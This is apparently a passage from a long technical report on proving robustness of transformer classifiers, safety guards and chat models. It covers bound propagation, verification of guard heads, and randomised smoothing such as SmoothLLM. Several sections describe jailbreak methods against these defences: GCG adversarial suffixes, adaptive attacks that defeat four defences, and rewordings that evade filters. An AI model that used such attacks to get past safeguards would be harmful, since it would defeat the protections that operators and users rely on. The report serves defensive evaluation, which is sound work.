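When the input varies, the query and the key can both vary, and each score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. The surface $qk$ is saddle-shaped, so no single plane fits it closely everywhere. If $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$, two planes are guaranteed to lie on or above it:

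$$qk \le k_U q + q_L k - q_L k_U \qquad \text{and} \qquad qk \le k_L q + q_U k - q_U k_L$$

For $q$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $k$ in $[0, 2]$, these are $2q - k + 2$ and simply $k$:

| $q$ | $k$ | True value $qk$ | Plane $2q - k + 2$ | Plane $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At $q = 1$, $k = 0$, the plane $k$ is exact and the plane $2q - k + 2$ is too high by 4. At $q = -1$, $k = 2$, the plane $2q - k + 2$ is exact and $k$ is too high by 4. The error of $2q - k + 2$ is $(q+1)(2-k)$, and the error of $k$ is $(1-q)k$. In general, each plane's largest error is the product of the two ranges' widths, here $2 \times 2$. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, which is why linear relaxation works much better for tiny changes than for large ones.

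Shi and colleagues always used the same choice of plane, which in this example is $2q - k + 2$ and reaches 4, although the product never exceeds 2. A score then adds up many such products, along with their errors, before the softmax is applied.

For the softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials and the division with straight lines. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives curved bounds that are provably tighter in most cases. Suppose attention is split between two words, and the difference between their scores can be anything from −2 to 2. When the scores are equal, each word gets a weight of 0.5. At that point, the older linear bounds allow any weight from 0.21 to 0.91, while the paper's best bounds for two words allow 0.32 to 0.67. The curved bounds suit convex optimisation solvers, but a verifier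 that passes linear bounds from layer to layer can't use them directly.

### How the slack builds up

The ranges computed for one layer are used to compute the next layer's. If they are all twice as wide as they should be, the largest possible error in each product is four times as large, and the next layer's ranges become wider still.

Verifiers also lose accuracy because they bound each operation separately. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that such methods add up the worst cases of the separate operations, even when no single input is the worst case for all of them. In one example, a change to one word increases the attention it receives but lowers its value. A verifier that bounds attention and value separately combines the highest attention with the highest value, which no actual input can produce.

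The result is a false alarm, in which the lower bound on the margin is negative even though no input in the perturbation set changes the label. Ataei notes that existing verifiers for attention give no guarantee of how loose their bounds are.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues show roughly how quickly this gets worse. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews on two public datasets, Yelp and SST. They certified how far the embedding of one word could move without changing the label. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that did change it. Each result below is an average over 10 test sentences of at most 32 words, using straight-line distance.

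| Layers | Certified radius, Yelp | Nearest label-changing word, Yelp | Ratio, Yelp | Ratio, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% | 29% |

On Yelp, the nearest word that changed the label was about as far away with three layers as with one, which suggests that the bounds had become looser and the models had not become much more fragile. This is uncertain because the perturbation set also contains points that don't represent any word, and some of these may change the label at a shorter distance. Interval propagation did far worse, with a certified radius on Yelp of 0.00031 with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

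To get these results, Shi and colleagues removed a division from the normalisation step in each layer, which made the models easier to verify with little change in accuracy. They did not attempt BERT, then a standard large text model, because it was too hard to verify tightly. When two words could change instead of one, the average certified radius of the three-layer Yelp model fell to 0.035.

### Better bounds since 2020

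Liu and colleagues improved the bounds for products. The lower of the two upper planes is always the better bound at any given point, but the minimum of two planes has a kink. Carrying both planes through every layer would make the number of planes grow exponentially. Their method, BuFFeT, rewrites the minimum with a ReLU:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \text{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$$

It then replaces the ReLU with its lower line $\alpha z$, as in the toy network. The result is again a single plane, $(1-\alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$, which is a valid bound for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the plane $q + 1$, which is too high by 2 at each of the two corners where one of the original planes was too high by 4.

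The fast version of BuFFeT sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule. The slower version adjusts all the values of $\alpha$ together to raise the lower bound on the margin, using the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks. It can stop as soon as the bound becomes positive.

They compared both versions with the 2020 method on ten sentiment classifiers, five for each of the same two datasets. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. They ran 140 verification tasks on each model, 1,400 in all, and each task allowed one word's embedding to change.

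With one layer, the new methods did little better than the baseline. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's with the fast version and up to 3.6 times with the slow one. For TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. The slow version did worse than the baseline on only one task. These factors are the best results on individual tasks, so the typical gain was smaller. Liu and colleagues also cite newer verifiers, including one from 2021 that they describe as faster and more precise, but did not compare BuFFeT with them.

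On the six-layer SST model, the slow version took 16 minutes per task on average, compared with 13 seconds for the fast version and 11 seconds for the baseline, all on two professional graphics cards. Each certificate covers a single message, so checking 1,000 sample messages with one changeable word each would take the slow version about 11 days on the same hardware. A bank that retrains its model every month would have to repeat these checks each time, on a model far larger than the SST one.

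### The distance to the bank's model

This comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B in place of the bank's model. The parameter counts for the two research models below are estimates based on their layer sizes and exclude word embeddings.

| | Shi and colleagues, largest model in the main tests | Liu and colleagues, six-layer model | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 6 | 32 |
| Parameters | 1.6 million | 9 million | 8 billion |
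| Width of the attention layers | 256 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Input | up to 32 words | one review text | up to about 128,000 tokens |
| Changes covered | one or two words | one word | any rewording, ideally |
| Output | one label | one label | an answer of many tokens |

The bank's model has over 800 times as many parameters as the six-layer model. Llama models also keep the division in normalisation that both research groups removed from their standard transformers. Their feed-forward layers multiply pairs of uncertain quantities, whereas those in the research models use ReLUs.

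The problem in the last row of the table may be the most serious. A classifier runs once and returns scores that the verifier can compare, whereas a chat model runs once for each token. Even if the program always picks the most probable token, the bounds may be too loose to show which token that is, and the verifier then has to follow every candidate. With two candidates at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible answers, and somebody still has to decide whether each one is harmful.

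Wadhwa and colleagues ran a verifier on much larger models, but it checks one fixed prompt at a time and none of that prompt's altered versions, so this gap remains.

### The case that proofs will scale

The more optimistic view is that transformer verification is simply young. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the subject as little studied so far, and some of the recent gains are large. Ataei developed a method to bound attention and values together instead of one operation at a time. For small changes, its error shrinks with the square of the size of the change. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, its bounds were tighter than those from two standard forms of linear relaxation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results are for single heads whose inputs vary directly, so they don't certify GPT-2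 as a whole.

Graphics cards should help too, because linear relaxation consists mostly of matrix arithmetic, which they do well. Liu and colleagues found that the slow version of BuFFeT took roughly 30 to 100 times as long as the baseline regardless of the number of layers, and they conclude that it should scale to more complex models. However, the baseline took 9 to 11 times as long with six layers as with three. If that growth continued, a 32-layer model of the same width would take about an hour per task with the baseline and about three days with the slow version of BuFFeT. This crude extrapolation suggests that depth alone would not make the computation impossible.

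A third possibility is to train models so that they are easier to verify. The slow version of BuFFeT leaves the weights alone and adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to reduce $\log(1 + e^{-\underline{m}})$, where $\underline{m}$ is the lower bound on the margin. Training for verifiability can use the same quantity but adjust the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \log\big(1 + e^{-\underline{m}_\theta(x)}\big)$$

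Certified training rewards a large margin that the verifier can prove, whereas ordinary training rewards a large margin only on the example itself. This favours weights that keep the ranges narrow from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that trained smaller text networks this way, using interval bounds. The method requires more computation at each training step, and it can reduce accuracy because the same weights are optimised for two aims.

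The bank could train the model to be easier to verify during fine-tuning, since it is training the model anyway, but a small LoRA adapter may not be enough. The adapter leaves the original weights in all 32 layers fixed, and much of the looseness in the verifier's bounds would come from those weights, which were not trained with verification in mind.

### The case that they won't

The measured improvements are small compared with the losses from depth. In the 2020 experiments, each added layer reduced the ratio of the certified radius to the distance to the nearest label-changing word by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4. At that rate, even BuFFeT's best improvement would make up for only one to three extra layers, and the bank's model has 26 more layers than the largest model tested. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and distances and BuFFeT's advantage grew with depth,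 but the gap between three layers and 26 is very large.

Recent work has also made the theoretical limits more precise. Ataei proved that finding the worst case is NP-hard for one attention head and two tokens, if both tokens can vary within boxes (ranges set separately for each number). The hardness comes entirely from the product of query and key, not from softmax. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a bound within 0.5% of the output's total range once the score can vary by a moderate amount. This leaves open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee an error of, say, 5%, which might be enough for many certificates.

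Bergsträßer and colleagues studied whole transformers that read texts of any length, using a simplified model in which each position attends only to the single highest-scoring position. Deciding whether such a network accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which by their account means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the problem in less than doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two networks accept exactly the same texts is just as hard, and a bank would have to prove this to show that fine-tuning had changed no decision. The results also hold when numbers have fixed precision.

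The reason is that a small transformer can check an enormous count. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct networks whose size grows only polynomially with a number $n$, but whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For $n = 6$, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ symbols. The bank's model can't read a text nearly that long, so this obstacle doesn't apply to it directly. Trained models may also never learn such counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode them and would therefore be easier to verify.

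Ataei also shows that the exact worst case for one attention head is easy to compute when each word comes from an explicit list of alternatives. For the earlier 20-word message with its 95 trillion versions, the calculation needs only about 500 scores. The method requires each position to vary independently, so it no longer applies after the first attention layer, where what the model stores at each position can depend on all the words.

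## What can be proved about a narrower claim or a smaller part?

Verification gets easier when the claim covers less or the network is smaller. Researchers have used this to prove results about tiny transformers built for the purpose, and to check the last layer of a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters. The usefulness of such a proof depends on which sentences it covers, which is hard to determine because a verifier works on regions of numbers rather than text.

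### Points that no sentence reaches

Whole sentences can be embedded as well as words, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. A proof about all points near a message's embedding may therefore cover hardly any real messages besides the original, and an ordinary paraphrase may fall outside the region. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this the embedding gap.

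They measured it on a classifier that recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which some laws may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. A model with 22 million parameters converts each question into an embedding, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the embedding. They verified only the small network. They drew a cube around the embedding of each of 3,400 questions, extending 0.005 in every direction, and an approximate verifier proved that the classification stayed the same throughout 89% of the cubes. They then made 144,500 altered versions of the questions, for example by misspelling, deleting or repeating words. Fewer than 2% of these had embeddings inside any cube. For medical questions, the verifier proved the same property for 98% of the cubes, but the cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences.

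Larger cubes contain more sentences but are harder to verify. When the cubes around the robot questions were ten times as wide, they held 38% of the altered versions, but the same verifier could not verify any of the cubes. A high success rate in a verification study can therefore mean only that the regions were tiny.

### Regions built from sentences

The remedy that Casadio and colleagues propose is to start from sentences of like meaning. They take a question, generate several rewordings, embed them all and draw the smallest box that contains them. If $x_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of sentence $i$, the box allows each coordinate to range over

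$$\big[\min_i x_{ij},\; \max_i x_{ij}\big]$$

They first rotate the space so that the sides of the box follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the box long where rewording moves the embedding and thin elsewhere. The table gives results for the robot questions before any special training. The last column counts the sentences inside all the regions, including regions the verifier could not prove.

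| Region | Proved by approximate verifier | Proved by exact verifier | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 0.005 in each direction | 88.7% | – | 2.0% |
| Cubes, 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Boxes around word-level rewordings | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| One box around all the questions, trimmed to exclude others | 0% | – | 50.9% |

The boxes in the third row have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, so their advantage comes mainly from their shape. An exact verifier is practical here because the classifier is small, and using one makes a considerable difference.

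Casadio and colleagues got a larger improvement from training. They repeatedly searched each box for the point that the classifier handled worst and trained on it. This raised the share of word-level boxes that could be verified from 11.7% to 45.1%, while accuracy on ordinary test questions fell by about one percentage point. Simply adding reworded sentences to the training data helped little and often made the boxes harder to verify.

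### Do the regions hold the right sentences?

Counting the altered sentences inside a region is only a partial test, because the same rules generate both the sentences used to build the regions and those used to test them. A later experiment by Casadio and colleagues added rewrites by Vicuna, a chat model, and counted only proved regions. The best classifier had 73.5% of its medical regions proved, and these contained 70.6% of the rewordings. For robot questions, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%. But the number of test sentences equals the number generated to build the regions, so they appear to be the same sentences. That would explain why the percentages are so close. It is still unknown how many paraphrases by real customers the regions would contain.

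A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues checked for this with altered versions of questions from the opposite class. At most 3 in 3,400 proved regions contained at least one for the robot questions, and none did for the medical ones. One of these sentences was "You a liar", so the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a question about being a robot. For a filter this is mostly a minor problem, since it blocks or redirects a harmless message.

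The rewordings are less reliable than these low rates suggest. Two people rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For Vicuna's rewrites of the robot questions, one rater judged that 20% no longer deserved the original label and the other judged that 24% didn't, and they often disagreed about which ones. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. Drawing a box around such a rewrite makes the specification wrong, and the verifier cannot detect the error.

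Larger embedding models didn't help. With a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the proved share fell to 11.6% for the robot questions and 24.9% for the medical ones, because the boxes became far larger.

### Swapping gendered and toxic words

A second approach changes the embedding so that the words of interest lie close together, and then verifies the whole transformer. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model that uses a description of a person to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The aim was to prove that changing the gendered words never changes the prediction.

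They first trained the word embeddings to pull gendered words together and push unrelated words apart. They then froze the embeddings, trained a transformer on top of them, and computed a certified radius $\epsilon_{\max}$ for each sentence, with every word allowed to move at once. A sentence gets a certificate if

$$\delta = \max_i \max_{j \in N(i)} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\max}$$

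where $z_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of words that should count as equivalent to it, and the distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. If the inequality holds, the proof covers every combination of substitutions, however many there are. In the experiments, $N(i)$ contained the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and "female", or of a toxic word.

The models had 3 to 10 layers, but each embedding had only 8 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues tested each model on 50 sentences:

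| Task | Layers | Test accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, gendered words | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Salary, gendered words | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments, toxic words | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The drop from 90% to 12% with two more layers may be due to looser bounds and not to a less fair model.

The 90% depends heavily on the prepared embeddings. The largest distance from "male" or "female" to any neighbour was 0.0003, in a space whose coordinates span about 3.4. Without that preparation, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and the verifier certified no sentences. The proof therefore shows that the transformer doesn't magnify a difference that training had already made tiny. This is a legitimate way to build a model, but it doesn't carry over to a downloaded and fine-tuned one, whose embeddings serve many other purposes.

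The neighbour lists are also imperfect. "Deer" and "lion" are among the closest words to "female", which is harmless here because it only makes the claim broader than necessary, but a missing word matters more. The salary descriptions can also say "Husband" or "Wife", and these two words were about 0.0006 apart after training, twice the distance that a certificate requires. About 39 of the 50 sentences would pass at 0.0006, compared with 45 at 0.0003, based on the distances that Chen and colleagues list.

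For toxic comments, a certificate means that the model keeps flagging a sentence when other listed terms replace the toxic ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this would also stop users from evading the filter by misspelling an insult. But the guarantee covers a misspelling only if its embedding lies within the certified distance, and somebody would have to check that for each spelling. The list of toxic terms also includes the ordinary word "gay", so a sentence could provably stay flagged after that word replaced an insult.

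Extra training on sentences with synonyms raised the share of inputs certified for another three-layer toxicity model from 0% to 44%, while its accuracy stayed at 91%.

### Verifying only the last layer

The bank's guard is probably too large for either method. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the problem by leaving most of the network out of the proof. A guard condenses a message into one list of $d$ numbers, its representation $h$, and a final classification head turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

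$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The guard flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues verify only this head.

They fine-tuned three guards, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the last with a LoRA adapter. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each guard and drew rotated boxes around the representations, adapting a method from earlier work by Casadio and others. They aimed to prove that every point in a box scores above the threshold.

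This has an exact answer. Since $\sigma$ rises with $z$, the lowest score comes from the lowest $z = w \cdot h + b$, and each coordinate contributes to $z$ separately. If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the minimum is

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)$$

Each coordinate with a positive weight takes its lowest value, and each with a negative weight takes its highest. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates, and the result is exact.

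Suppose that $d = 2$, $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, and that three toxic texts have the representations $(1, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$. Their values of $z$ are 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which give scores of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97, so the guard flags all three. The smallest unrotated box has a first coordinate between 1 and 3 and a second between 0 and 3. Its minimum is

$$z_{\min} = 0.5 + \min(2, 6) + \min(0, -3) = -0.5$$

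The score at the corner $(1, 3)$ is 0.38, below the threshold, so the box contains a counterexample. None of the three texts is near that corner, which combines the first coordinate of one text with the second coordinate of another.

The result depends on the box as well as the guard. A box turned by 45 degrees fits the line of the texts more closely. The lowest $z$ in it is 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the same guard passes on the same texts.

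### What the counterexamples mean

Every configuration failed in the experiments. For each of the three guards, the single box around all the toxic texts contained a point that the guard would pass, and so did each set of smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. Kezins and colleagues give one result per set, and presumably one bad box is enough for a set to fail, so some of the smaller boxes may contain no such point.

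They correctly conclude that all three guards have provable safety holes, but for the single boxes the proof adds little. Some of the 10,000 texts already scored far below the threshold. The lowest score with the Llama guard was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. The box contains every text used to draw it, so any of those texts that the guard misses is already a counterexample, and no formula is needed. These misses are the most useful finding because they are real texts. In a separate evaluation, the Llama guard had flagged all 100 toxic texts.

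The formula's own counterexamples are harder to use. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn such a point back into a message, so the bank couldn't add it to its training data or check whether it is toxic. The point may be a corner, like $(1, 3)$ above, that no message maps to. With 4,096 coordinates, a box has $2^{4096}$ corners, and 10,000 texts can be close to only a negligible fraction of them.

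The boxes also fitted the Llama guard badly. A box drawn from 9,900 texts contained only 23 of the 100 other texts used to check it. Smaller boxes raised this to at most 28. GPT-2's single box contained 83, but it also contained many harmless texts.

The probabilistic version replaces the box with a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the representations. The head only adds up weighted coordinates before applying $\sigma$, so each bell curve produces a normal distribution of $z$, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The share above the threshold is

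$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A weighted average over the bell curves gives what Kezins and colleagues call certified coverage. They calculated it at the threshold that best balanced missed toxic texts against false alarms, and at a lower one that caught all 100 toxic texts in their evaluation. The numbers of flagged texts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

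| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, balanced threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Toxic texts flagged, of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Coverage, lower threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless texts flagged at the lower threshold, of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |

For Llama the two thresholds are the same.

"Certified" seems too strong a word for these percentages. The calculation is exact for the fitted curves, but nothing guarantees that toxic texts follow them. For Llama, the fit ignores correlations between coordinates because 10,000 texts are too few to estimate them. Coverage is well below the measured detection rate for BERT and Llama and slightly above it for GPT-2. The GPT-2 difference could be chance with only 100 texts, but coverage is clearly not a guaranteed minimum. It is an estimate in the sense used earlier, with no stated confidence. Counting how many of the 10,000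 texts score above the threshold would give a simpler estimate without any fitted curves.

BERT's 100% must be a rounded figure, because one of the 10,000 texts scored 0.07, below even the lower threshold of 0.13. At that threshold the guard also flags 59 of 100 harmless texts, too many for any bank to accept in a filter on customer messages. Neither coverage nor the box tests count these false alarms, so a guard that flagged every text would get a perfect result on both.

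### What a certificate would give the bank

If the bank's guard passes the box test, the bank knows that the guard will flag any message whose representation falls inside the box, including messages that nobody has written yet. Empty space in the box does not weaken a positive result, since the proof then also covers some points that never occur. The test also needs little computing. Kezins and colleagues report using about four GPU-hours for all their experiments, including training the guards, so the bank could repeat the test after every monthly retraining.

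The certificate wouldn't prove that the representation of a reworded toxic message falls inside the box. That depends on the whole network below the head, which the proof leaves out, and an attacker would look for wordings that fall outside. The bank also can't use the box as an extra check on live traffic, because it would have to compute a message's representation to test whether it is inside, and getting the guard's own score from that representation takes almost no extra computation.

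A developer could also easily get a certificate without improving the guard, by leaving out the toxic texts that it misses or by shrinking the boxes until they pass. The bank should therefore ask what share of new toxic messages falls inside the certified boxes, and how many harmless messages the guard flags at the same threshold.

The method of Chen and colleagues comes closest to proving the bank's most modest claim, that replacing listed words never changes the guard's label, but only for a tiny model with specially trained embeddings. The bank could run such a model alongside its large guard and block any message that either flags. Similarly, Casadio and colleagues suggest using a small verified filter to send sensitive questions to a rule-based system before they reach the language model.

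With this arrangement, any message that the small guard provably flags stays blocked, whatever the large guard does. But the bank gets the false alarms of both guards. And if the small guard performed like the three-layer toxicity model, the guarantee would cover only about half of the toxic messages the bank tested, and it would hold only for substitutions from the list.

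## What do guarantees obtained by wrapping a model promise?

A wrapper is a procedure built around a model. It might alter incoming messages, compare several answers, or discard answers that fail a test. Its guarantees follow from the procedure and from measurements of the model's behaviour, so they don't require tracing ranges of values through 32 layers of attention. The same method works for the bank's model and for one that a company offers only over the internet. But the guarantee covers only the combined system, so it doesn't apply when someone reaches the bank's model without the wrapper.

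### Perturb, run, vote

The best-known wrapper is randomised smoothing. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where it adds random noise to the pixels. For text, the system makes many copies of a message, randomly hides or replaces some tokens in each, runs the model on every copy and combines the results, usually by majority vote.

A simple argument shows why this makes proofs possible. Suppose the system hides each token with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, and let $g(x)$ be the share of such copies that the guard flags as harmful. An attacker changes $d$ tokens of $x$ to get $x'$. Whenever the masks hide all $d$ changed positions, the copy of $x'$ is identical to the corresponding copy of $x$, so the guard gives both the same label. This happens with probability $\beta^d$, and therefore

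$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The inequality holds for any guard and any $d$ substitutions. If the system hides a quarter of the tokens and the guard flags 95% of the copies of a harmful message, at least 20% remain flagged after one token is changed, and at least 1.25% after two. Both bounds are below half, so they certify nothing under a majority vote. Hiding more tokens makes the copies of the original and altered messages overlap more, but gives the guard less text to classify. Hiding three quarters would keep the flagged share above half for up to two changes, but only if the guard still flagged 95% of the copies of the original message.

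### SmoothLLM and its premise

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes SmoothLLM, a smoothing wrapper for whole chat models. It randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in $N$ copies of a prompt, collects $N$ answers and has a judge label each one safe or harmful. It then returns an answer from the winning side. If a single copy gets a safe answer with probability $\alpha$, the probability of a safe vote is

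$$\Pr(\text{safe vote}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where a tie counts as safe. With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the vote is safe 99.4% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it is safe only 36.7% of the time, which is slightly worse than running a single copy. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the single copies have, so the guarantee depends on knowing $\alpha$ for attacks that nobody has seen yet.

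SmoothLLM derives $\alpha$ from an assumption about attacks such as GCG, which appends a suffix of odd-looking tokens found by a search algorithm. The assumption is that such a suffix stops working once $k$ of its characters change, so $\alpha$ is the probability that the random changes hit at least $k$ characters of the suffix. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changed characters and $k = 6$, $\alpha$ is 97.8%.

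In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this premise on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it did not hold. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the success rate was roughly $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, where $k$ is the number of characters changed. When the changes fell on consecutive characters, it levelled off at about 4%.

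Their replacement, published in November 2025, assumes only that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon) \Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters change})$$

In their worked case, an organisation wants a safe vote at least 95% of the time and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The curve drops below 5% at $k = 6$, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.93 for the prompt above. They recommend ten copies, although three would give 98.6% by their formula.

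The weak point is how Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$. The assumption concerns a single suffix, but the fitted curve seems to average over many. As with violation rates across prompts, a low average can hide a few suffixes that nearly always work, and the vote fails against those no matter how many copies the system runs. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they note that attacks written in ordinary language need a higher $k$, presumably because a request keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors.

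### How much can be certified in the worst case?

The overlap argument requires no assumptions about how attacks behave. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a general form of it in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* to find how many token changes a smoothed detector can provably withstand. They also attacked several defences as hard as they could, which gives an upper bound on the robustness of those defences.

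Their attack, a variant of GCG, appends a 20-token suffix to a harmful request. The attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and optimises the suffix against the defended system. They tested it on 50 requests with Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, pairing each model with four non-random defences: a filter for improbable text, two that add reminders or example refusals to the prompt, and a protective prompt found by training. The defended models refused none of the requests in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other. When the attacker optimised the suffix against the undefended model instead, the defended models refused 70% to 100% of requests. The judge only checks for stock refusal phrases, so an answer without one counts as a success for the attacker even if it is useless.

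The same attack left 62% to 88% of requests refused when used against three randomised defences. Chen, Wei and colleagues don't take this as evidence of real robustness, because twenty added tokens are enough to change what a request means. For example, an attacker could append an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, and a detector could reasonably classify the result as harmless. The researchers conclude that randomness mostly makes effective suffixes harder to find.

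To get a proof, they treat the worst case as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy $z$ is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting $z$ from the original message $x$, and its cost is the probability of getting it from the attacked message $x'$. The weights of the flagged copies must add up to the measured $g(x)$. The least favourable detector flags copies that are common for $x$ and rare for $x'$. One therefore sorts the copies by the ratio

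$$\frac{p(z \mid x')}{p(z \mid x)}$$

and takes them from the lowest ratio upwards until the weights reach $g(x)$. The total cost is the lowest possible value of $g(x')$.

With masking, the ratio is always 0 or 1. It is 0 if any changed token remains visible, since $x'$ can't produce such a copy, and 1 if the masks hide every changed token. This gives the earlier inequality. Replacing tokens at random instead of masking them gives an equal or slightly better bound at the noise levels used, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. If all one knows about the detector is $g(x)$, no method can prove more than this.

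### Two tokens, at a very low threshold

The detectors in these experiments were ordinary language models instructed to label a request safe or unsafe. Damaged text confuses them, so another model first repaired each copy. Chen, Wei and colleagues hid or replaced 10% of the tokens, ran 1,000,000 copies of each prompt, and used a lower bound for $g(x)$ that holds with 99% confidence for each prompt. In the earlier ranking of evidence, the result is a proof with a stated error probability.

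The average number of certified token substitutions was 2.02 for a GPT-4o detector with random replacement. With masking, the average was 2.00 for GPT-4o, 1.82 for Llama-3-8B and 1.00 for Vicuna-7B.

For short requests, there isn't much to gain from certifying more than two tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues marked the words that make each request harmful, and estimated that an attacker could change 2.12 tokens on average before the request might lose its harmful meaning. With masking and GPT-4o as the repair model, the certified number rose to 2.76, above this estimate. GPT-4o can guess missing harmful words from the context, so the detector may flag messages that no longer contain them.

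The threshold is the more serious weakness. The system flags a message if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. Masking one token in ten leaves an attacker's changed word visible in 90% of copies, so a majority vote could not certify even one change. The low threshold makes the certificates possible, as results for three detectors with masking show. The last column follows from the requirement that $\beta^d$ exceed the threshold.

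| Flagged share needed | Average substitutions certified | Most the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

Even a perfect detector would get no certificate at a threshold of 10%, but at 0.0046%, a harmless message triggers an alarm if the detector misreads one noisy copy in 22,000. Chen, Wei and colleagues set the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they say this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

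A live system would also have to tell whether a message's true flagged share is above the threshold. If that share is exactly 0.0046%, the bank needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing a single flag. At a million messages a day, the detector would have to run 100 billion times daily. With fewer copies, the bank would easily catch plain harmful requests, since nearly all their copies are flagged, but it might miss the attacked ones the certificate covers.

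Longer messages allow larger certificates. When Chen, Wei and colleagues repeated each request five times and masked a quarter of the tokens, the average certificate rose to 6.84 substitutions, close to the maximum of seven that the inequality allows at that noise level. In a separate test of suffix attacks, the system padded each message and left its first ten tokens untouched. It certified an average of 6.57 substitutions with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These certificates cover substitutions in the padded region, not a suffix of arbitrary length, and none of the certificates in either test covers inserting or deleting tokens.

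The certificates cover changes to the 50 tested requests and took about two weeks to compute on eight H800 graphics cards. In production, an attacker starts from a plain request that the bank has never seen, and the relevant certificate is the one around that request.

### Two smoothing schemes from 2026

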